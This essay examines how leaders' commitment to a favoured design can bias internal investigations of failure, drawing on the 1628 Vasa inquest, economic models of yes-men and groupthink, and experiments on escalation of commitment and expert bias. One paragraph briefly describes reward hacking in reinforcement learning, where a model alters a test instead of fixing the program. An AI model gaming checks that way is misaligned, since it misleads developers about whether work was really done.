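# How leaders' commitment to a technical bet distorts internal investigations of failure

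## What the claim is and what would count as evidence for it

Organisations often investigate their own serious failures, at least at first, because their staff know the equipment and can start at once. But those staff also answer to the leaders who chose the equipment. If the leaders have staked the organisation's money or reputation on one design, blaming the design means telling them they chose badly. The claim is that this pressure leads investigators to blame a careless operator or a faulty part when the evidence points to the design. This is hard to prove, and one very old case illustrates most of the difficulties.

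### The Vasa inquest

The Swedish warship Vasa sank in Stockholm harbour on 10 August 1628, minutes into its first voyage, and 30 people died. According to Vrak, Stockholm's museum of wrecks, King Gustav II Adolf had ordered it in 1625 along with a sister ship, Äpplet. He wanted it at sea for his war against Poland-Lithuania. The Council of State questioned the captain, Söfring Hansson, the day after the sinking. According to notes of that session, transcribed in the Vasa Museum's *Förhör med kapten Söfring Hansson dagen efter Vasas förlisning* (2015), he blamed the loss on a single fault, which was that the ship heeled too easily.

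On 1 September the king, who was with his army in Prussia, wrote to the Council that the Vasa had been lost through the ignorance and carelessness of the people who were supposed to handle it (Vasa Museum, *Kungens brev till Rådet*, 2021). The Council had organised an inquest before his letter arrived. According to the Vasa Museum, a commission of 17 councillors and naval officers met at the royal palace on 5 September. Its chairman, Admiral Karl Karlsson Gyllenhielm, was the king's older half-brother.

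Only part of the minutes survives, transcribed in the Vasa Museum's *Den bevarade delen av protokollet från förhöret som hölls 5/9 1628* (2015), but the testimony in it is surprisingly frank. Jöran Matsson, the ship's master, who had stowed the ballast, described a test at the quay before the voyage in which thirty men ran back and forth across the deck. The ship heeled by one plank on the first run, two on the second and three on the third. Vice Admiral Klas Fleming then told the men to stop, because a few more runs would have capsized it. Matsson said he had told Fleming that the hull was too narrow at the bottom and had no belly. Fleming had replied that the shipbuilder had built ships before and that Matsson need not worry.

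The builders testified next. The designer, Henrik Hybertsson, had died the year before. His successor, Hein Jacobsson, said that he had followed Hybertsson's dimensions and the king's command, and had even made the hull one foot and five inches wider than Hybertsson specified. When the prosecutor asked why a faultlessly built ship had capsized, Jacobsson and Hybertsson's business partner, Arendt de Groote, said that they did not know, and that God must. De Groote added that he had told the king the ship's length and breadth, and that the king had liked it and wanted it so. The prosecutor answered that even if the king had wanted such a ship, the people who understood the matter better should have told him the truth about it. The minutes end with the opinions of eight men whom the commission had consulted, all of whom thought that the ship carried too much above the water for what lay below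 it.

The inquest nevertheless named no official culprit. The Council had imprisoned Captain Hansson for questioning straight after the sinking, but nobody was punished, and all the witnesses were eventually promoted. The Vasa Museum interprets the proceedings as partly political theatre, because the commissioners could not accept the builders' defence without embarrassing the king and could not spare men who were needed for the war. *The 1628 Vasa Inquest in Sweden* (2018), an article in the Journal of Law and Medicine, criticises the inquest more broadly for not dealing adequately with flaws in design, oversight, subcontracting and communication.

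Fred Hocker, an archaeologist at the museum, later spent three years with colleagues measuring every timber in the salvaged hull. He told The World (2013), a news programme, that the decks were heavier than the guns required and that the design was "simply flawed from the beginning". He found no evidence for the popular story that the king, who had approved the design, changed the dimensions after building began.

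### Causes, inquiries and bets

Water came in through Vasa's open gunports, and the museum's historians think closed ports would have kept it afloat that day. The open ports were a proximate cause, the event or defect that directly produced the failure. NASA's definition requires that the failure would not have happened without it. A root cause is an earlier condition or decision without which the failure, and others like it, would have been unlikely. For Vasa, that was a hull with too little of the ship below the waterline.

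An investigator can keep tracing the causes of the Vasa's sinking back to a designer who had never built a ship with two gun decks, or to a king whose officers, according to the Vasa Museum's *Blame game*, "were afraid to tell him the truth". Evidence from the wreck does not determine where the investigator should stop. *Assessment And Reporting Guidance*, a guideline for nuclear facilities, describes the root cause as "the stopping point" of the assessment. By that definition, choosing the root cause is the same decision as choosing when to stop asking why (the stopping rule).

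Naming a cause is also different from assigning blame. Under *Annex 13*, the accident investigation standards of ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. States must also set up an investigating authority independent of anyone who could interfere with its objectivity. In the commission of 1628, by contrast, a prosecutor accused the witnesses in turn, which gave each of them reason to deny everything.

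An internal investigation is an inquiry that an organisation runs or controls into its own failure. In an independent investigation, the organisation does not control the investigators' appointment, pay, scope, access or published text. Independence comes in degrees, since an organisation can give up some of these powers and keep others. The Vasa inquest was about as internal as an inquiry can be, because the Crown's councillors and officers examined the loss of the Crown's ship. A re-investigation is a second inquiry into a failure that already had an official explanation.

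A technical bet is a design, architecture or method to which an organisation's leaders have committed money, reputation or strategy before anyone knows how well it will work. Ordering another copy of a proven ship is therefore not much of a bet. Vasa's design qualifies because shipwrights of the time worked from experience and could not calculate stability in advance. The Vasa Museum notes that the mathematics for doing so was more than a century away.

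The leading AI companies' biggest technical bets are scaling and reinforcement learning, two ways of making models more capable. Scaling means improving models mainly by using more computing power, data and training. In reinforcement learning, a grader judges a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Companies rely on it for models that reason through long problems and work on their own. Both are bets because the companies must pay for chips, data centres and training runs, and promise results to investors and customers, before they learn how good the next model will be.

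Reward hacking is a known hazard of reinforcement learning in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by altering a test instead of fixing the program under test. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before or between its actions. Investigators can read it afterwards, though it may not accurately explain why the model acted. Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend, for example to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests. When a model misbehaves, its developer may find a gap in the alignment training or, much more awkwardly, a fault in the reinforcement learning that made the model capable.

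### Where a commitment can enter an inquiry

Leaders' commitment to a technical bet can prevent an inquiry from starting, because if managers write off a failure as a one-off, nobody looks for its cause. In Stockholm, by contrast, the captain was being questioned within a day. Once an inquiry exists, someone sets its scope, meaning the dates, systems and questions that investigators may examine. If the scope begins on the morning of the accident, they cannot look at a contract from three years earlier.

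The commitment can also affect which evidence investigators gather. In its letter of 12 August, the Council promised the king that it would question more witnesses and consult experts in seafaring, and it did both. Yet the commission never questioned Fleming, the chairman's deputy in the navy, who had watched the ship roll at the quay and let it sail anyway. The commitment can then affect which cause investigators choose, since the same testimony can support a finding about open gunports or a finding about the hull.

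Leaders can also have a sentence softened, or strike it out if they hold a redaction right, the power to remove material from the published report. Or they can accept the finding and order a repair that leaves the design alone. A fault can also be corrected without an official finding. Captain Hansson told the inquest he feared that the ship Jacobsson was then building would capsize like Vasa, because it was being built the same way. Jacobsson answered that he had to follow the dimensions he had received, and the prosecutor told him to ask other knowledgeable men first. Jacobsson completed Äpplet about a year after the sinking, and he had made it wider than Vasa. Vrak attributes the change to doubts he had before Vasa's launch, so the inquest may not have caused it. Either way, no official verdict had named the fault he acted against, so anyone who judged the navy by its verdicts alone would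 miss the correction.

### Five conditions

An internal inquiry that spares its masters will always look suspicious. A case counts as distortion by a technical bet only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Leaders had committed themselves to the design before the failure.
2. Evidence against the design was available to the investigators.
3. Their finding omitted the design or demoted it to a minor factor.
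4. A later inquiry outside those leaders' control named the design as a cause.
5. Documents or testimony show that the commitment was the reason for the omission.

The Vasa case does not pass because it is hard to say what the commission found. The king's commitment and the evidence against the hull are both on record, and Hocker's measurements come from well outside the king's control. But although the expert opinions in the commission's papers include the right answer, no surviving verdict adopts it.

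The evidence for the motive is weaker still. No surviving document records a commissioner admitting that he held back for the king's sake. The prosecutor may have rebuked de Groote because he refused to let anyone use the king as an excuse, or because he wanted to shift the blame from the king's wishes to the silence of the king's servants. The museum plausibly infers that the commission was protecting the king, but it also cites the needs of the war, which would have mattered even if the king had never seen the dimensions.

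### Rival explanations

Evidence of motive matters because investigators may also stay silent about a design for several ordinary reasons. The most innocent is ignorance, since they cannot report a flaw they do not understand. Ignorance is a poor explanation in Vasa's case, because the experts identified the cause correctly by judgement alone, although nobody in 1628 could have calculated the ship's stability.

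Haste is harder to rule out as an explanation. The commission seems to have heard its witnesses in a single day, in the middle of a war, and a hurried inquiry tends to stop at the most immediate cause. But haste should hide causes in which nobody has a stake about as often as it hides problems with the leaders' chosen design. If investigators took their time on everything except the design, that would point to something other than haste.

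Fear of liability also distorts investigations, but it leads people to hide anything that could bring punishment or a lawsuit, including poor maintenance or a drunken crew, even when no technical bet is involved. Jacobsson and de Groote were answering a prosecutor, and they might have said the same about a ship the king had never looked at. To distinguish this fear from commitment to a technical bet, we need an organisation that admits to expensive faults elsewhere and stays silent only about the design its leaders chose.

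Some investigators sincerely believe that a failed design was sound. Johan Isbrandsson, who looked after the navy's older ships, told the commission that he could see no fault in Vasa, that it seemed stiffer than the Kronan, another royal ship, and that he thought such a ship could not capsize. He may have been covering for colleagues, or he may have meant it. An inquiry full of people who believed what he said would clear a bad design in good faith.

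Finally, hindsight can mislead the critics of an investigation. According to the Vasa Museum, large new warships at the time were commonly unstable when they entered service, and shipyards had accepted ways of fixing them, such as adding planking at the waterline or removing a deck. The test at the quay looks damning now, but an officer who saw the ship roll in July 1628 had some reason to think the yard could correct the fault later. Hocker also had the whole hull in a museum, while the commission had a wreck in 32 metres of water. A later inquiry may be right that the design was at fault and still be wrong that the first investigators should have seen it.

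### The cases that nobody reopens

The claim is that when a design really was a root cause of a failure, an internal investigation is less likely to name it if leaders had bet on that design, and that the bet causes the difference. Internal investigations miss causes for many reasons, so they will often fail to name the design even when no leader is committed to it.

Famous cases are weak evidence of how often internal inquiries miss the cause of a failure, because the public learns of a missed cause when an outsider later contradicts the insiders. Suppose that a favoured design caused 1,000 failures, and that outsiders reopened ten of them and found each time that the internal inquiry had missed the design's role. Those ten reversals would look the same whether insiders had missed it in only those ten failures or in 900.

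Requiring a later outside inquiry builds this selection into the test. The requirement has to stay, because without it any suspicion would count as evidence. But it excludes every internal inquiry that blamed the favoured design straight away, since nobody had a reason to reopen those, and every distortion that went undetected. It also favours disasters that involved deaths and public money over quiet commercial failures. And outsiders can be wrong, or can have a stake of their own, as a rival firm or a litigant does.

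Internal inquiries that did blame the leaders' design therefore deserve as much attention as the scandals. In an experiment, a researcher can randomly assign which participants are committed to a choice and compare *p* with *q* directly, but only in a setting much smaller than a navy. Re-investigated failures can show that distortion happens and how, but estimating how common it is requires cases that someone picked before knowing how they would turn out.

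## Models of how a commitment narrows the causes investigators can find

Investigators might leave the leaders' design out of a report because they never consider it as a cause, or because they suspect it and keep quiet. A reader of the report could not tell which. Researchers in safety science, economics and management have modelled both possibilities, mostly in settings other than technical bets. But economists have also modelled how an organisation may benefit from leaders who are slow to change their minds.

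### Where the search stops

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wrote in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) that people tracing an accident backwards tend to stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach a familiar kind of mishap that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix. What is familiar and fixable depends on the investigator, so an operator, a designer and a judge can trace the same events and stop at different causes.

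A technical bet can affect each of these stopping points without anyone lying. Operators leave logs of what they did on the day, while the reasons for a design may survive only in leaders' memories of old meetings. Operator error is a familiar explanation, whereas a new design has few known ways of failing. A safety department can retrain operators next week, but it cannot order a redesign of the product the company has spent its money on. An investigator who stops at the operators may well have found a real and fixable cause but left a design flaw in place, just as closing Vasa's gunports would have left its hull too narrow.

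Written procedures also influence which causes investigators find. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined the accident models in eight investigation manuals, meaning the assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight manuals used what the researchers call complex linear models. The researchers concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its accident model, and that these causes typically become the specific problems the organisation fixes. Because they studied manuals, they could not show what the same investigators would have found with different instructions.

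Investigators may not notice that they are using a model. A bulletin from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, describes the usual accident models, such as falling dominoes and slices of Swiss cheese, as rarely visible or explicitly recognised. Reiman and Rollenhagen write that a mistaken theory of safety may survive even a major accident, because people can explain the accident afterwards in a way that fits the theory.

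Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, objects to the idea of a root cause, arguing that accidents result from many factors together. If he is right, there is no single root cause for investigators to miss, but a leader's commitment to a technical bet could still lead them to leave out one of the factors.

### Growing surer of the wrong answer

More evidence does not necessarily help a team that has left the true cause off its list. Suppose a company is testing a new machine, and exactly one of three things is at fault: the core design, the operators or a supplier's part. Each test fails with probability 0.8 if the design is at fault, 0.2 if the operators are and 0.1 if the supplier's part is.

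An open team starts by giving the design a 40% chance of being the cause, and the operators and the supplier 30% each. After a failure, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each starting probability by the probability of a failure under that cause, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the design, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the operators and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for the supplier. The design's share is therefore 0.32 / 0.41, or 78%. A closed team does the same arithmetic but starts by giving the design 0% and the operators and the supplier 50% each.

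| Team and cause | Before testing | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open team: design | 40% | 78% | 94% |
| Open team: operators | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| Open team: supplier | 30% | 7% | 1% |
| Closed team: operators | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Closed team: supplier | 50% | 33% | 20% |

If the design is at fault, the closed team grows more confident in a wrong answer with every failure. The team is right to suspect the operators more than the supplier, since the failures are twice as strong evidence against the operators. It will feel that its investigation is converging.

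The closed team's forecasts contain a warning sign. Before testing began, the closed team gave the first failure a probability of 0.15, while the open team gave it 0.41. For two failures in a row, the open team's probability was 0.271, about eleven times the closed team's 0.025. However many failures the closed team sees, it will never expect more than one test in five to fail, even though the machine keeps failing four times in five. Serious failures are often unlikely under every explanation, so a low probability is a warning sign only when a team that kept the design on its list of possible causes gives a much higher one, and someone has to make that comparison.

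Reluctance to blame the design is much less harmful than refusal. A team that starts by giving the design a 1% chance of being the cause, and splits the rest evenly among the other causes, raises that to 5% after one failure, 21% after two, 53% after three and 83% after four. A team that starts at zero stays there, because zero times anything is zero. Isbrandsson, who told the Vasa commission that he thought such a ship could not capsize, was close to that position if he meant it. Even a reluctant team may blame the design too late, because an organisation may not survive more than one failure.

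The example assumes that both teams agree on the 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. In a real dispute, they could argue about those numbers too. A team could keep the design on its list and still protect it by insisting that a design fault would have produced different evidence.

### Saying what the boss thinks

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models workers who, unlike the closed team, may not report what they believe, even though the firm wants accurate information.

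In *Why Yes Men*, the economist Robin Hanson models a boss who needs to estimate some number, such as the best value of a design parameter. An employee can also estimate it, and his answer is more accurate if he works harder. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own and wants to reward the employee's effort. If nobody will ever learn anything more about the number, she can judge his answer only against her own estimate, so she has to pay him according to how close he comes to it. This works fairly well while he doesn't know her estimate, because careful work brings him closer to the truth and so, on average, closer to her estimate. Once he can guess her estimate, he does better by moving his answer towards the guess.

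The gap between an investigator's best estimate and what he reports can be large. Suppose his evidence indicates that the design accounts for 70% of a machine's failures, and he guesses from his boss's remarks that she would say 30%. Suppose also that the variance (the average squared error) is 1 unit for his evidence, 3 for her opinion, and 1 for his guess about her opinion. With no other information, his best estimate of the truth gives his evidence four fifths of the weight, which comes to 62%. His best estimate of her opinion gives his guess about it four fifths of the weight, which comes to 38%. If his pay depends on matching her, he reports 38%, and she receives what looks like independent support for her view.

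Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest, and that workers' tendency to agree with their bosses is likely to make decisions more centralised. The problem should be worse in an organisation with a technical bet, because staff already know what their leaders think when those leaders have publicly staked its future on a design. It should be milder where engineers can rebuild the machine and see whether it still fails, because the boss can then judge them by the result rather than by her own opinion.

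Other economists dispute how general the result is. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz prove that a suitably designed contract can get the worker both to exert effort and to report truthfully. This answers Prendergast well in theory, but an investigator's career usually depends less on a contract than on vaguer things, such as whether senior people think he has good judgement. In Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men*, a person who alone knows how accurate he is may defy an instruction in order to look talented, and some investigators presumably do build their reputations by contradicting the boss.

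An investigator may also slant a finding for the organisation's good. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the decision-maker's preferences, except that he gives no weight to the value she gets from rejecting every project. He tends to recommend projects that look better to her, even when both of them would be better off with a different one. By analogy, a safety engineer who badly wants something fixed might recommend new training for operators, which the leaders will approve, over a redesign that they would probably reject in favour of doing nothing.

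### Denial that spreads

Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models people who come to believe the convenient answer, unlike yes-men, who know or at least suspect that they are shading the truth. Members of a group share a project, see the same good or bad news about it, and then each decide how much effort to put in. After bad news, a member can accept it and stop working, or deny it, by explaining it away or forgetting it, and carry on. Denial lets members feel hope instead of dread while they wait for the outcome, but it also leads them to put effort into something they should have dropped.

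Colleagues' denial affects how hard it is for someone to accept bad news about a project. If the project is still worth pursuing despite the news, their blind optimism does everyone some good, which makes the news easier to accept. But if continuing does harm, their denial makes the future worse, so the truth is more painful and the temptation to deny it is stronger. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle.

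In a made-up example using his equations, full effort by everyone is worth 1 to each member if the project is sound and −2 if it is not, and half of each member's result depends on colleagues. The project had an 80% chance of being sound at the outset, effort lowers a member's payoff by 0.1, and feelings about the future count for 0.9 as much as the outcome itself. Members then get news that the project is unsound. If her colleagues accept the news and stop, a member gets 0 by accepting it too and at best −0.2 by denying it, so she accepts it. If her colleagues carry on, she gets −1.9 by accepting the news, because she anticipates the loss their work will cause her, and −1.74 by denying it, so she denies it. Everyone would be better off if they all accepted the news and got 0, but no member can bring that about alone.

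Denial in this model also tends to spread from managers to workers. Workers may lose their jobs if managers invest too optimistically, while managers lose little if workers try too hard, so workers' willingness to face facts follows their managers' much more than the reverse. Bénabou expects the worst delusions in groups that are hard to leave, and in ventures with new and complex technology that usually pay off but have a small chance of disaster. An internal investigator at a company that has bet on one design may be in both situations.

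In Bénabou's model, the group has received clear bad news. His mechanism therefore differs from normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known defect because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. He also distinguishes it from herding, in which people with private information copy one another, because everyone in his model saw the same signal.

His evidence for sincere delusion was suggestive. He cited research by Cheng and colleagues on the American housing bubble, which found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or outside analysts to buy a house at the peak. People who privately expected a crash are unlikely to have done so. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated thinking across a whole firm.

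The model also implies that an organisation should decide how free its investigators will be before a failure occurs. Once bad news has arrived, members who care a great deal about hope may unanimously want to silence whoever repeats it. Before any news arrives, the same people would choose to protect dissenters, partly because a group that habitually buries bad news cannot fully trust good news either. Bénabou uses this to explain why organisations set up whistleblower protections and devil's advocates in advance.

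### Subjects that nobody can raise

Chris Argyris (1982) distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*. Single-loop learning means correcting an error without questioning the instructions, as a thermostat does when it turns the heat on because the room has fallen below 68 degrees. Asking whether 68 degrees was the right setting would be double-loop learning. Argyris thought quality control and audits are designed for single-loop learning. Retraining a machine's operators is also single-loop learning, while asking whether the company should have built the machine is double-loop learning.

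He argues that organisations can correct known errors that pose little threat to anyone, and threatening ones if hiding them would be more dangerous. They tend not to correct errors whose discovery would expose how people hide errors, or whose correction would break the organisation's norms. People hide those errors and then hide the fact that they are doing so, for instance by keeping files "just in case" a superior asks. At one large newspaper, top managers who treated each other as rivals insisted on a new structure and financial information system instead of discussing the rivalry. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones were hidden inside the new system.

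*When honesty seems impossible*, an essay on how officials withhold bad news, draws on a later article in which Argyris added that when a threatening subject becomes undiscussable, the fact that it is undiscussable becomes undiscussable too. In an engineering firm where nobody questions the chief executive's favourite architecture, for example, everyone would say they were free to question it if asked in a meeting. An investigator there could hardly write that the architecture was off limits, because that would mean both raising the forbidden subject and admitting that it was forbidden.

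Toegel and Barsoux (2019), in *It's time to tackle your team's undiscussables*, warn against treating all silences in a team alike. There can be a gap between what people think and what they say, as at the blood-testing company Theranos, where engineers knew that their device did not work but could not say so. There can also be a gap between what people do and what they know, when team members behave in ways they do not recognise. A promise of confidentiality would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

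Argyris based his account on organisations he had studied, and the pattern he describes is easy to recognise. The account is harder to test, because someone who believes that organisations camouflage the subjects they avoid can treat a lack of evidence as more camouflage. Evidence for the account should at least show that people discuss a subject in private and that it is missing from the minutes.

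### The case for a resolute leader

Several economists have argued that a leader's commitment is often worth having. In the model in Rotemberg and Saloner's *Visionaries, Managers, and Strategic Direction* (2000), a firm can reward employees for new ideas only if it puts those ideas into practice. A chief executive with a "vision", meaning a bias towards certain projects, changes which ideas the firm will adopt. Employees who work on the favoured projects can then expect to be rewarded for their ideas, so they try harder.

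Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2012) give the fullest argument in *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture*. In their model, a leader makes an initial judgement about the organisation's situation and announces a strategy. The followers then receive their own information and act, each trying to match the leader's final strategy. The leader learns more and settles on that strategy before the results come in. Because the followers know the leader may change course, each guesses at the change and their efforts diverge. A resolute leader, who overrates the initial judgement, changes course less, so the followers' guesses are closer together and the organisation gains.

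A contract that punished the leader for changing course would be a less credible commitment than a stubborn personality, which is harder to change. Once the followers have acted, the leader and the organisation would both gain from cancelling the contract, and the followers can foresee this.

Bolton and colleagues give the example of Sony's commitment to a technical bet, the Blu-ray disc, under its chief executive Howard Stringer. Sony's engineers, software developers and retailers would each have preferred to wait until they knew Blu-ray would win, but it could win only if all of them invested. Stringer's resolve helped persuade them to invest, though it also risked tying the whole company to a losing technology. Bolton and colleagues also cite a study by Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen of candidates to run companies in buyouts and venture capital deals, in which execution skills and resoluteness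 were the strongest predictors of success.

Under their formula, the ideal leader is only modestly stubborn. The case for resoluteness is strongest when the leader and the followers start out equally well informed. In that case, if the later information is as precise as the leader's first judgement, a perfectly rational leader would give the first judgement 50% of the weight in forming a final belief, while the ideal resolute leader would give it 53%. The ideal figure would rise to 69% if scattered effort did ten times as much damage. A leader who ignores new information completely is always too stubborn.

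The formula also distinguishes the leader's beliefs from the leader's actions. In the basic case, a perfectly rational leader gives the first judgement 71% of the weight in the final strategy, because the followers have already acted on the announcement. The ideal resolute leader gives it 73%, so most of that leader's adherence to the first judgement is compatible with reading the evidence correctly.

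Resoluteness does more harm when the leader's later information comes from the followers. If they expect the leader to ignore them, they copy the announced plan. Their actions then reveal nothing about what they know, and the leader is right to ignore them. Bolton and colleagues call this a dictatorial equilibrium and note that such a culture can outlast the leader who created it. In the World Economic Forum's *The curse of overconfidence* (2019), economists describe a model in which leaders persist with bad policies to protect their reputations, and both overconfidence and the mere suspicion of it make this worse.

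### What an honest investigation costs

A resolute leader discounts late information, such as a finding that the favoured design caused a failure. If investigators are free to reach that finding and leaders will act on it, everyone working on the design knows that the plan may change, so some engineers will keep their old skills up to date and some suppliers will delay building a factory. Preventing investigators from reaching it keeps everyone working on the same design, but that design may not work.

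Leaders cannot avoid this trade-off by being resolute at the start and open-minded after a failure, because people who expect them to open up later will hedge from the beginning. Open-mindedness seems to have no downside after a failure because people have already done much of the work and only the next decision remains. But an organisation that people expect to investigate failures honestly gets weaker commitment from the start, even if nothing ever fails.

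The models suggest ways to limit the drawbacks of commitment. Rotemberg and Saloner found that profits may rise further if objective managers, rather than the visionary chief executive, decide which projects to investigate. They meant new projects, not accidents, but a similar division could apply to a failure, with investigators identifying the cause and leaders deciding whether to continue despite it. Van den Steen likewise finds that a chief executive's strong beliefs help when they concern strategic decisions but may do damage when they concern decisions that belong to subordinates. Diagnosing a failure seems to belong with the subordinates. The drawback of this division is that people who read that the design is at fault will wonder how long the leaders can keep backing it, but the leaders would not have to misread the evidence in order to continue.

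Each mechanism leaves different traces, so a researcher with access to an organisation could try to tell them apart.

| Mechanism | What a researcher could check |
|---|---|
| Causes missing from the list | Investigators name the design more often when their instructions mention it. Until then, they keep underestimating how many more failures will occur. |
| Prendergast's yes-men | Findings move towards the leader's opinion once investigators learn it, and away again if a decisive test is coming. |
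| Bénabou's groupthink | Staff defend the design in private and risk their own money on it. Those with the most to lose and the fewest ways out deny the most. |
| Argyris's undiscussable subjects | Staff blame the design in private, the minutes never mention it, and everyone says that it is open to discussion. |
| Bolton's resolute leaders | Resoluteness helps most where leader and staff are about equally well informed. In a dictatorial culture, staff actions reveal little beyond the announced plan. |

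Confidential interviews are the most useful single way to tell yes-men from sincere deniers, because only the yes-men are likely to speak differently in private. A change of leader also helps identify yes-men, who are likely to adjust their findings as soon as they learn what the new leader thinks. Investigators in a dictatorial culture may keep giving the old answers for years, even if the new leader would welcome better ones.

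## Experiments on commitment, bad news and paid experts

Companies whose leaders are fully committed to a design may differ from other companies in many ways. For example, their designs might be better, and their investigators would then be right to blame the design less often. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who is committed to a choice, or who pays an expert for an opinion. Researchers have done both, but with students, forensic psychologists and pollution auditors rather than engineers.

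### Standing by one's own choice

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had participants play an executive at a fictional company whose profits had been falling for years. Some participants chose which one of the company's two divisions would receive research funding, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen it. They then saw how the division had done over the next five years and decided how much more money to give it. Staw reported that people gave a failing division more when they had chosen it themselves, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment.

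*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) points out that the right amount to invest in such an exercise is usually unknown. Researchers therefore compare people who chose the project with people who inherited it. This can show that making a choice changes what people do afterwards, but not that those who chose the project are wrong, because those who inherited it might be giving up too soon.

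Attempts to repeat Staw's result have had mixed success. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a catalogue of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support.

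Schultze and colleagues did find the effect in three experiments with students at the University of Göttingen. All participants learned that the division was failing, read expert reports about it, and then decided how much of €20 million to give it. The last column shows the gap between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers varied.

| Experiment | Participants | Average given by people who chose the division | Average given by people who inherited it | Gap in standard deviations |
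|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 204 | €10.00 million | €8.56 million | 0.3 |
| Third | 164 | €11.48 million | €8.66 million | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 204 | €10.05 million | €7.74 million | 0.6 |

These effects are moderate. With a gap of 0.6, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had inherited the division would be more generous about a third of the time.

The first experiment in the series gave a less clear result. Participants had €8 million to divide, and some could request an expert report before deciding. Among those who could, participants who had chosen a failing division gave it €3.74 million, hardly more than the €3.60 million given by those who had inherited it. However, the experimenters never handed over the reports, and Schultze and colleagues suspect that this artificial procedure removed the effect.

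### Reading the bad news

In research on software projects, the "mum effect" is staff's reluctance to report trouble, and the "deaf effect" is managers' failure to heed such reports. The Göttingen experiments bear on the deaf effect because they tested how participants responded to bad news they already had.

Committed people may avoid unwelcome evidence. Many researchers believed this because of a 1987 study by Conlon and Parks, in which people responsible for a failure preferred information about the past to information about the future. But Schultze and colleagues noticed that the study had only 12 people in each group, and that the item these people chose most often explained why earlier research projects had succeeded or failed, which anyone deciding whether to continue would want to know.

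In their second experiment, the researchers offered participants twelve expert reports, six for more funding and six against, and let them read up to six. To raise the stakes, they told those who had chosen the division that people at a scientific conference would see their photograph and a description of their decisions. Even so, these participants picked favourable and unfavourable reports in almost equal numbers.

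The bias appeared when participants judged what they had read. In the third experiment, they rated each report's credibility, its relevance and its author's expertise on scales from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 20 people who had read the reports without making an investment decision. People who had chosen the division tilted their ratings by 0.40 points towards continuing, while people who had inherited it did not tilt theirs. When the researchers allowed for the tilt statistically, the link between choosing the division and spending more on it weakened by about a third.

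If investigators behave the same way, a balanced list of sources is weak evidence that an inquiry was fair. A team could interview the design's critics and file their memos, then decide the critics were not very credible.

In the fourth experiment, the gap between the groups was about the same size, but the people who had chosen the division were barely biased compared with the neutral readers. Those who had inherited it were biased against it by 0.31 points. Schultze and colleagues think their neutral readers slightly underrated the favourable reports, which would make the result consistent with the third experiment. If they are wrong, newcomers can be unfair to a project too, and an outside inquiry that blames a predecessor's design deserves some of the suspicion that people usually direct at insiders.

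The researchers also randomly varied the quality of the reports. Some were well argued and others were weak, such as one that discussed demand in the Mongolian and Tibetan markets. Replacing weak reports against the division with good ones reduced the average investment by €1.9 million, while having chosen the division raised it by €2.3 million. Good evidence therefore made nearly as much difference as commitment, and there was no sign that it had less influence on people who had chosen the division. They were more like a team that is initially reluctant to blame the design than one that has ruled it out.

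How to reduce the bias is less clear. One proposed remedy is to make people answer for their decisions, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), who followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested another remedy in a working organisation, separating responsibility for later decisions from responsibility for the first one, and found conditional support for it. An organisation that did this after a failure would keep the people who chose the design out of the inquiry, but the investigators might still work for them.

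### Working for one side

Courts have long worried that expert witnesses favour whoever hires them. Studies of real cases find this pattern, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that such studies cannot show why it occurs, because lawyers may hire experts who already agree with them. A company's leaders can do the same when they choose who investigates a failure.

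In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) studied experts whom neither side had chosen. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two tools for assessing offenders if they would come back a few weeks later to score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned. A retired lawyer told them they would be scoring sex offenders whom the state might confine after their sentences. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence, and gave a talk of about 15 minutes suited to that side. All the experts then scored the same three main files, and only four guessed that it was an experiment.

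The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. On the Psychopathy Checklist, where a score of 30 or more is usually taken to indicate danger, it averaged about three points. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. The gap was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which leaves less to the assessor's judgement.

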